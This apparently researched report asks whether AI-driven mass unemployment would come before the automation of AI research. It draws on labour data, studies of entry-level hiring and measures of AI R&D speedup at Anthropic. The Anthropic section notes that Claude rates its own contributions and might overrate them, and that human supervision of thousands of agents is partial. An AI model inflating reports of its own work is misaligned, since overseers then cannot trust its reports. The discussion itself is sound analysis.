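# Whether Mass Job Losses from AI Would Come Before or After the Automation of AI Research

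## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could put large numbers of people out of work. It could also take over the research that makes AI better, which thousands of people at a handful of companies now do. Economists, AI researchers and company executives disagree about which would happen first. The worry behind the question is that people may ignore AI until it takes their jobs, and by then AI may already be doing AI research.

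A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, raised the worry in almost those words under a post by a user called yams. The commenter suspected that people shrug off progress in AI because they assume it won't take their job, and that only massive job losses would make many of them care. The commenter thought AI might have taken over AI research entirely "before massive job losses begin in a way that matters to regular people". yams doubted both claims, arguing that other events, such as an alarming accident, could make limits on AI popular, and that AI would need far less ability to cause politically worrisome unemployment than to set off an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement of AI by AI. yams also objected to merging all the stages between present systems and vastly superhuman ones, because nobody has a good record of predicting which stages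 must come before others.

### The terms

Displacement means that a worker loses a job, or never gets hired for one, because AI does the work. The definition includes hiring because a firm can shrink without dismissing anybody. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the Beige Book, the US Federal Reserve's digest of reports from business contacts, as reporting that many contacts thought even modest use of AI would let them leave some posts unfilled or skip a class of entry-level recruits. Mass displacement here means that AI raises national unemployment by about five percentage points or more for at least a year. This is an unofficial working threshold for this comparison.

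Exposure, a much weaker notion, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. High exposure does not mean that anyone has lost a job. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, treats exposure studies as an upper bound on what current models could automate. One such study found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46 percent of workers, counting the software that developers were likely to build around it. Faster work leads to job losses only if employers decide they need fewer workers.

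AI research, often called AI R&D in the literature, covers all the work of improving the most advanced AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cycle. Researchers come up with ideas, choose among them, and design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling data. They then run and monitor the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and the results lead to new ideas. AI can help at any stage, so "automation" can mean anything from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that run the whole cycle. In this report, the automation of AI research means that AI does nearly all of it, including choosing what to try, and people add little to its speed. The field calls the speedup that engineers get from AI help "uplift", and it can be large long before that point.

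An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round faster than the last. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose definition opens the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so could design even better ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in terms of labor in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI. They use the term only for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

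AI could take over AI research without any explosion following. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, and a growing AI workforce may or may not outrun that difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues model the balance with a growth equation:

> dA/dt = c · A^(λ − β + 1)

Here A is the quality of AI software, c is a constant, λ measures how much additional research labor increases progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If such values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates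 are uncertain, with 90 percent intervals that extend below 1 for two of the three subfields, and the equation leaves out possible shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A fast takeoff would last months, and a slow one would last years or decades.

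### Four dates for any kind of work

"When will AI take over accounting?" is really four questions, and the answers can lie years apart.

The capability date is the date on which an AI system exists that could do the work. People can disagree about this date even when they are judging the same technology. In the LessWrong discussion, yams claimed that AI of GPT-4's generation could automate more than 30 percent of human labor in developed countries if doing so were economical. The commenter put the share of jobs at 1 percent at most, because GPT-4 was too unreliable. yams was counting work that a firm could automate if it paid an engineer $200,000 a year or more to replace a call-center employee on $30,000, while the commenter was counting work that a firm could trust the AI to do. It seems tidiest to make reliability part of the capability date and to count the engineering as part of adoption.

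The next date is when AI does the work at scale. The time between the two dates is the adoption lag, during which employers redesign how work gets done, check whether they can rely on the output, and decide whether the saving is worth the trouble.

The effect then has to show up in statistics. Government agencies publish unemployment and hiring figures for ordinary jobs on a schedule, but no such series exists for AI research. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies' disclosures of how much research they have delegated to AI are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. Outsiders could therefore learn of the change well after it had happened.

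The political response usually comes last. According to Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs between 1999 and 2011 because of China's entry into the world trading system, and the shock later helped elect Donald Trump in 2016. But even a small number of white-collar layoffs could provoke a backlash against AI, according to the same article, so politicians may respond before job losses show up in the statistics.

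Change of this kind builds up gradually, so each of these dates marks when the change crosses a threshold that the person making the comparison has chosen.

### How people compare different dates

Much of the disagreement about the order comes from people having different dates in mind. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that it is too quick to treat technological unemployment as the next problem and wilder developments as much further off. He based this on AI's capabilities, and found it odd to suppose that AI would fully outcompete low-skilled workers decades before high-skilled ones, since this assumes that the same things are hard for AI as for people.

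Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* has the opposite emphasis, and part of its case is about how AI will be used and where its revenue will come from. It argues that research is worth less to the economy than people assume and that the company that pays for it captures little of the benefit, so most AI systems will be put to profitable use elsewhere. Both positions could be right, because AI companies employ so few researchers that AI could take over their work while nearly all AI revenue came from other industries. The essay also argues that research jobs are harder to automate than they look, because they demand independent action and coherence over long stretches of work. This claim does bear directly on Karnofsky's position, which is also about what AI can do.

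People confuse statistics with forecasts in the same way. In spring 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market. The article's headline was *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Statistics showing little effect by mid-2026 are some evidence against the early end of Amodei's time range, but they cannot settle a forecast that runs to 2030, and they are a poor guide to what AI could already do.

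Others are concerned with when a political backlash would come. Andy Hall of Stanford, in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), hypothesizes that a real backlash will come if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. That rise is well short of mass displacement as defined above. Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do and when may therefore reach different answers if one asks whether voters will react before AI takes over AI research and the other asks whether mass displacement will come before it.

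### The rule

To compare like with like, take the date on which AI is doing the work at scale, for ordinary jobs and for AI research alike. Job losses come first only if:

> capability date for ordinary jobs + their adoption lag < capability date for AI research + its adoption lag

The lag should be shorter for AI research than for other work. A company that has built a better model can use it for its own research almost immediately, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, while other employers still have to buy it, test it and reorganize around it. There is still some lag in AI research, because AI companies also have trouble fitting new tools into real work, and good scores on coding tests do not translate directly into faster research.

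For mass job losses to come first, AI must become able to do ordinary jobs before it can do AI research, and that head start must be longer than the extra time ordinary employers take, compared with AI companies, to adopt a capable system. If employers took four years longer, a head start of three years would not be enough.

The two capability dates also mark different achievements. Mass displacement requires AI to take over enough jobs across the economy to raise national unemployment by five percentage points, and these can be whichever jobs are easiest to automate. Automation of AI research requires AI to take over nearly all the work in a tiny field, so the date depends on the hardest part of that work. For example, a system could be brilliant at writing code while people still had to choose which experiments should get computing power.

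Meeting the condition does not guarantee that mass displacement comes first, or that it happens at all. AI could take over much of the work people do now without a lasting rise in unemployment, if displaced workers find other jobs. Tawil describes optimists who expect this, with AI creating more jobs than it removes. If they are right, the automation of AI research comes first by default, assuming it ever happens.

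The answer depends on three quantities: the gap between the two capability dates, the difference between the two lags, and how much one process speeds up the other. The inequality leaves out the third because it treats all the dates as fixed. In practice, AI that helps with AI research brings forward later capabilities, including the ability to do ordinary jobs. It may shorten the lags less. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that human and institutional responses may not accelerate along with AI. If so, faster research narrows the gap between the capability dates but leaves the difference between the lags unchanged. But AI assistants and existing software platforms can deliver new tools to users quickly, which would shorten the lag for ordinary jobs.

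Job losses can also affect the pace of AI research. Employers who replace staff with AI pay the companies that build it, and the money can fund more research, while dismissed workers may demand limits that delay it. The help researchers get from AI can affect which event comes first only until AI research is automated. After that, faster progress can only change how soon mass job losses follow.

### Why the order matters for safety work

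People who work on AI safety, which means keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophic harm, would prepare differently for each order. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* contrasts a "silent intelligence explosion" with a "turbocharged economy". In the silent case, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and institutions are still much like today's when extremely advanced AI arrives. Safety researchers would then do best to prepare for automating their own work, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. In the turbocharged economy, AI first spreads through many industries and puts large numbers of people out of work. AI is then a far bigger political issue by the time an intelligence explosion begins, which makes plans that depend on strong political will more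 realistic. But governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and very different groups may hold power. Forethought thinks the order is partly a choice, since funders and developers could speed up some uses of AI ahead of others, and it considers the silent path unusually dangerous.

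## What counts as mass job loss, and what employment data show

By the end of 2026 nobody had shown that AI had raised unemployment in the United States, let alone by five percentage points. Economists have found a smaller change, which AI may have caused. People in their early twenties are having more trouble getting jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI and whether it is an early sign of mass job loss.

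### Degrees of job loss

In the mildest case, employers hire fewer beginners without laying anyone off. The people they would have hired may take other jobs or stay in education, so the unemployment rate may barely rise.

A whole occupation can also shrink because employers dismiss experienced workers or stop replacing those who leave. This can be very hard on its workers, but it need not raise national unemployment if they find other work.

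National unemployment rises when displaced workers from many occupations are looking for jobs at once, but the rise may pass within a few years. The most severe case is lasting unemployment, in which displaced workers can't find other paid work. That would require AI that could also do most of the jobs they might move into.

Mass displacement here means a five-percentage-point rise in unemployment, about as large as the rise in the 2008–09 recession. US unemployment went from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, and was still above 9 percent at the end of 2010. The US labor force was 170.5 million people in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, so the same rise today would put about 8.5 million people out of work, in addition to the 6.9 million who were already unemployed.

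The comparison is only about size. A financial crisis caused the earlier rise, and employers hired again as demand recovered, but they might not do so if AI were doing the work. The threshold also requires AI to be the cause, so an ordinary recession that pushed unemployment to 9 percent would not meet it.

### US unemployment at the end of 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, from 4.1 percent in October and 4.5 percent in November 2025.

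These figures are compatible because the workforce is shrinking as baby boomers retire and the Trump administration cracks down on immigration. Economists now think that between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*.

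A low unemployment rate can hide job losses because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. If AI were driving many people out of the workforce, more people would probably say they want a job but aren't searching for one. The number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, according to IBTimes UK. One month of a volatile series is weak evidence, but other figures also point to a fairly healthy labor market. There were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October, and first-time claims for unemployment benefits fell in late November to their lowest level in more than 57 years.

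Job losses from AI might show up first in office work. Employment in information and in professional and business services changed little in November, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since a peak in May 2025. AI may have contributed to those cuts, but we can't tell from the total alone.

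The economists quoted in these reports pointed to volatile payroll numbers and a smaller workforce, not AI, to explain the November figure. Some thought that government and election spending had inflated the earlier gains. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher interest rates and partly because he expects companies to use AI for work that people used to do. For now, AI also supports employment. The Los Angeles Times credits the boom in AI investment with more blue-collar hiring, in a month when factories added 13,000 jobs and construction firms added 8,000.

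A better test is to compare workers by exposure. If AI were driving up unemployment, it should be rising faster among people in the most exposed occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against large job losses among experienced workers. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because graduates who have never had a job are hard to place in a comparison by occupation.

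### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The strongest evidence that AI is hurting beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of these firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each task, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

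The headline figure in the August 2026 update is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. So for every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been with the same growth as in the other jobs. Nearly half of that shortfall is growth that did not happen, and the rest is a fall in employment.

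The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they fired a fifth of their young staff. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The pattern across occupations makes AI a more plausible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or work with them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly use AI as a helper. The researchers suggest that AI is good at knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what beginners have to offer, and worse at what people learn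 through practice.

These numbers also provide a hard case for the threshold. Suppose that AI caused the entire gap. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 then comes to:

> 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample

Even if each missing job left one person unemployed, national unemployment would rise by about one percentage point, and probably less, because the ADP sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Young programmers who can't get hired while total employment holds up have therefore been displaced, but this is not mass displacement.

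The threshold is meant to date an upheaval across the whole economy, so it doesn't capture a drop in hiring of beginners, which affects only a small part of the workforce. The harm from that drop still seems important. A firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced people, and a generation that starts its career badly may feel the effects for decades.

### How much of the gap did AI cause?

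Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They also report several results that weaken the case that AI caused the decline in young workers' employment. Employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, but the difference shrinks to about 9 points once they account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. It is hard to know which number to prefer. The smaller one is better if something other than AI has hurt graduates' job prospects, such as the pandemic's damage to their schooling. But AI is especially good at the work graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

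The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percent in the ADP records but only 2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 percent, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. This suggests that the decline in white-collar industries is real but that the 19 percent figure does not apply to the whole country.

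Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the jobs people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a firm whose employees work from home has a reason to prefer experienced people even if it never uses AI.

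They tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure, which for remote work is about the gap between construction carpenters and financial analysts. When they analyzed AI or remote work alone, higher exposure predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

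Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced, because the paper measures both remote work and AI only indirectly. That criticism is fair for the AI measure. But for remote work, Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found that these firms later hired a smaller share of juniors.

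Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. Adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point difference only to 15 points, and they found a gap even in jobs that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and coded how senior each role was, while Brynjolfsson's group used payroll records and workers' ages.

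The early part of the decline is hard to attribute to AI. The share of new hires who were junior was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to Forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, by the Harvard economist David Deming. Interest rates are another possible cause, since the US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference, though they say their measure may not capture the effect on office work well.

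The later part of the decline is harder to explain without AI. By the Stanford group's measure, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR reports that when the group added further controls to earlier versions of the study, the decline in entry-level employment became notable only in 2024. By then AI was far more capable and more firms were using it. Most plausibly, something else started the decline and AI has since added to it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share.

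Figures for recent graduates in general don't settle the matter either. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that graduates had been losing ground to other workers since before the pandemic, when hardly any firms used generative AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. The institute's argument is weakened by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that, even in occupations that employ few graduates, young workers did worse in the more exposed jobs.

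### Danish workers who use AI

Most of these studies infer AI use from a person's occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records through December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said they had become more productive.

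*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found no effect of AI on earnings or hours worked, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. Its estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Employers had instead reorganized work, and staff had taken on new tasks such as overseeing AI output.

This is probably the best evidence that people can use AI widely at work without losing their jobs to it. It contradicts the American results less directly than it may seem to. A workplace that hires an experienced person instead of a beginner may record the same number of hours, and its records don't include the beginner it didn't hire. The Danish records also end before the American gap grew from 15 to 19 percent. They are evidence of what chatbots did in their first two years, but much weaker evidence about the systems companies were using in 2026.

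### Software developers

Software is the first place to look for displacement, because AI is unusually good at writing code. In January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20 percent since late 2022, based on payroll records through September 2025.

Total employment in coding-heavy occupations, however, was still growing in 2026, though more slowly than before, according to the SIEPR brief. The brief also cites a finding by Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, that postings for software developers had grown faster over the previous year than postings for other occupations.

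Employment of beginning developers can fall while job postings for developers rise, because the two figures cover different people at different times. For example, a company might start with 100 developers, 20 of them beginners. Over three years the number of beginners falls to 16, a drop of 20 percent, while the number of experienced developers rises from 80 to 86, bringing the total to 102. If the company then advertises ten jobs, up from six the year before, but wants experienced people for nine of them, its postings have risen sharply and a new graduate is no better off.

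Some evidence suggests that employers are behaving this way. Lambert and Schindler found that in occupations highly exposed to AI and remote work, the share of postings open to people with three years' experience or less fell by about 3 percentage points. Whatever caused this fall, a recovery in total postings would help beginners less than it used to.

Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Fast growth over one year doesn't show that postings are high, since they can grow quickly from a low base and still be well below their peak. Advertising a job also costs little, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

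The measured job loss also depends on which jobs count as software jobs. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that employment of "programmers" fell 27.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, while employment of "software developers", whose work involves more design, fell 0.3 percent. If these figures are right, the number of programmers has dropped sharply, but some of the decline may be relabeling, because an employer can turn a programmer into a developer by changing a job title.

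Software now has fewer openings for beginners, and one narrow occupation within it may have shrunk. The data do not yet show developers as a whole losing their jobs, even though few occupations are more exposed to AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company announcements suggest that AI is having a much larger effect on jobs. In June 2026, Outlook Business reported that AI had become the leading reason for job cuts. The SIEPR brief cites this article but expresses skepticism about such claims, with good reason.

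Blaming layoffs on AI makes a company look modern and efficient to investors, whereas blaming them on overhiring during the pandemic means admitting that managers made a mistake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that were already overstaffed. Both men have an interest in denying that AI destroys jobs, so their claims aren't conclusive either.

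Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI investments. Those layoffs fall outside the definition of displacement because AI isn't doing the work of the people who left. Layoff announcements also leave out hiring, so a company that dismisses 1,000 people in one division may be hiring 1,200 in another. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that had adopted AI systems for business grew by 10 percent over the following two years. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, since growing firms may be quicker to buy new technology, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adopting AI usually leads to mass dismissals.

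Administrative records are better evidence than statements companies write for investors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. So AI may well have displaced some of the workers who were laid off.

Company statements can also understate the effect of AI. Human resources executives told researchers that the effect shows up more in merged roles and in jobs that companies decide not to fill than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. This fits the payroll records, in which the gap for young workers comes from hiring. Companies rarely announce a decision not to hire, so a count of announced layoffs can miss most of the job losses caused by AI. It can also include many that had other causes.

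## What counts as automated AI research, and how far it has got

By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up AI research a good deal, at least at Anthropic, but people there still directed the work. If AI research were automated, AI would also choose what to try. It is hard to tell how far off that is, because companies publish figures that measure different things, such as how much code AI writes or how fast new models improve.

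### From faster researchers to a self-sustaining loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It splits the research cycle between the two main jobs at AI companies. Scientists choose ideas, design experiments and interpret results, while engineers write code and keep the experiments running. AI has helped most with engineering so far, so automation will probably move from engineering to the scientists' work.

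Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would be better at mathematics if its training data contained fewer badly written proofs. To test this, someone has to decide which proofs to remove, what size of model to train and what to compare it with. Someone then has to write the code, run the training, and judge whether any difference in scores is real and would also appear in a much larger model.

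At the uplift stage, AI might write part of the filter, explain an error message or draw the graphs. The researcher still makes every decision and combines the pieces.

An automated coder does all the programming. The researcher describes the filter and the comparison in words and gets working code, but still chooses the idea, designs the experiment and interprets the result. People may also have to watch the training run, because large runs go wrong in ways that call for rules of thumb and quick intervention. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on how well AI can help with these problems.

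Once AI can do most research tasks, the researcher can ask it to find out whether bad proofs hurt the model and get back a finished report. People still decide whether this project or another should get the computing power. They also catch mistakes of judgment, such as a filter that removed the hardest proofs along with the bad ones.

In this report, AI research is automated only when AI can do the whole process without anyone having to suggest the project. AI notices the weakness in mathematics, thinks of the proofs, picks this experiment over many others and uses the result to train the next model. People may still approve each step, but research would go almost as fast without them.

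A self-sustaining loop also requires each improvement to arrive sooner than the last, without extra staff or faster growth in computing power. After full automation, this happens if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Before then, the loop is weaker because a better model speeds up only the parts of research that AI already does.

AI progress could accelerate a lot before AI does all of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized Anthropic in May for overlooking this possibility in a report on the risks of Anthropic's models (METR 2026).

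### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, often with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations. Its tasks are too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. The first one listed for computer research scientists, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories, such as detecting and fixing problems in a training run.

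Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, which Epoch calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

Anthropic adopted this scale for the R&D Automation Index it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

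Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal work records, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work that AI produced. If Claude overrates its own contributions, the true figure is lower than 26 percent. But a bias that affected both months equally would not explain such a steep rise.

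The index does not mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to full automation. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, though they can't be following every step, because about 30,000 agents run at any one time on the company's main internal platform. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that delay all the others. Epoch concedes that its ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks AI must master to set off an intelligence explosion. Some tasks, such as writing memos, may not matter because AI systems might not need to do them to work with each other.

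### Why AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its software. The company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, but research did not become eight times faster.

One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If coding takes half the time in every research project and AI makes it instantaneous, projects can go at most twice as fast. At Anthropic, people's ability to review code has already become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

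Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what the eightfold increase implies about uplift. If each project needed a fixed amount of code, the increase could not have happened, because researchers could finish at most twice as many projects and would write at most twice as much code. They must be writing more code per project, perhaps for extra experiments that were once too much trouble. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model in which more code keeps helping, but by less and less:

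> U = M^β

Here U is the uplift, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. U stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 under a fairly wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other research work. It is more sensitive to β, which Kwa says is quite uncertain. If researchers spent only 30 percent of their time coding, U is about 1.9.

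The new code may also be worth less than the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. His colleagues at METR also use AI to make things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that maps a project's tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised the same concern in October 2025 and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, partly because code output kept climbing after AI was already writing most of it.

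Researchers who are 2.5 times as productive still don't make progress 2.5 times as fast, because they have to share a limited amount of computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

> research speedup = (uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no additional computing power, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are rough guesses, but the calculation shows how researchers could produce eight times as much code and make less than twice as much progress.

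### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on the speed of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores on many tests of AI ability. From October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

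According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published alongside the model in September, found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. That is compatible with AI accounting for 80 percent of a doubling, because AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. The card also put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As recently as April, Anthropic had described the acceleration from AI as "well short" of a doubling.

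There are three reasons not to rely heavily on METR's number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at the rest of research. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that details of the speedup would help other developers go faster. But according to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, which makes the number somewhat more credible.

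Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

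Staff told METR, however, that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon. McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic therefore seems close to having an automated coder, with people still supplying most of the scientific judgment.

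### Can AI finish a research project alone?

OpenAI makes a stronger claim. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That would put OpenAI somewhere between an automated coder and the automation of most research tasks. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

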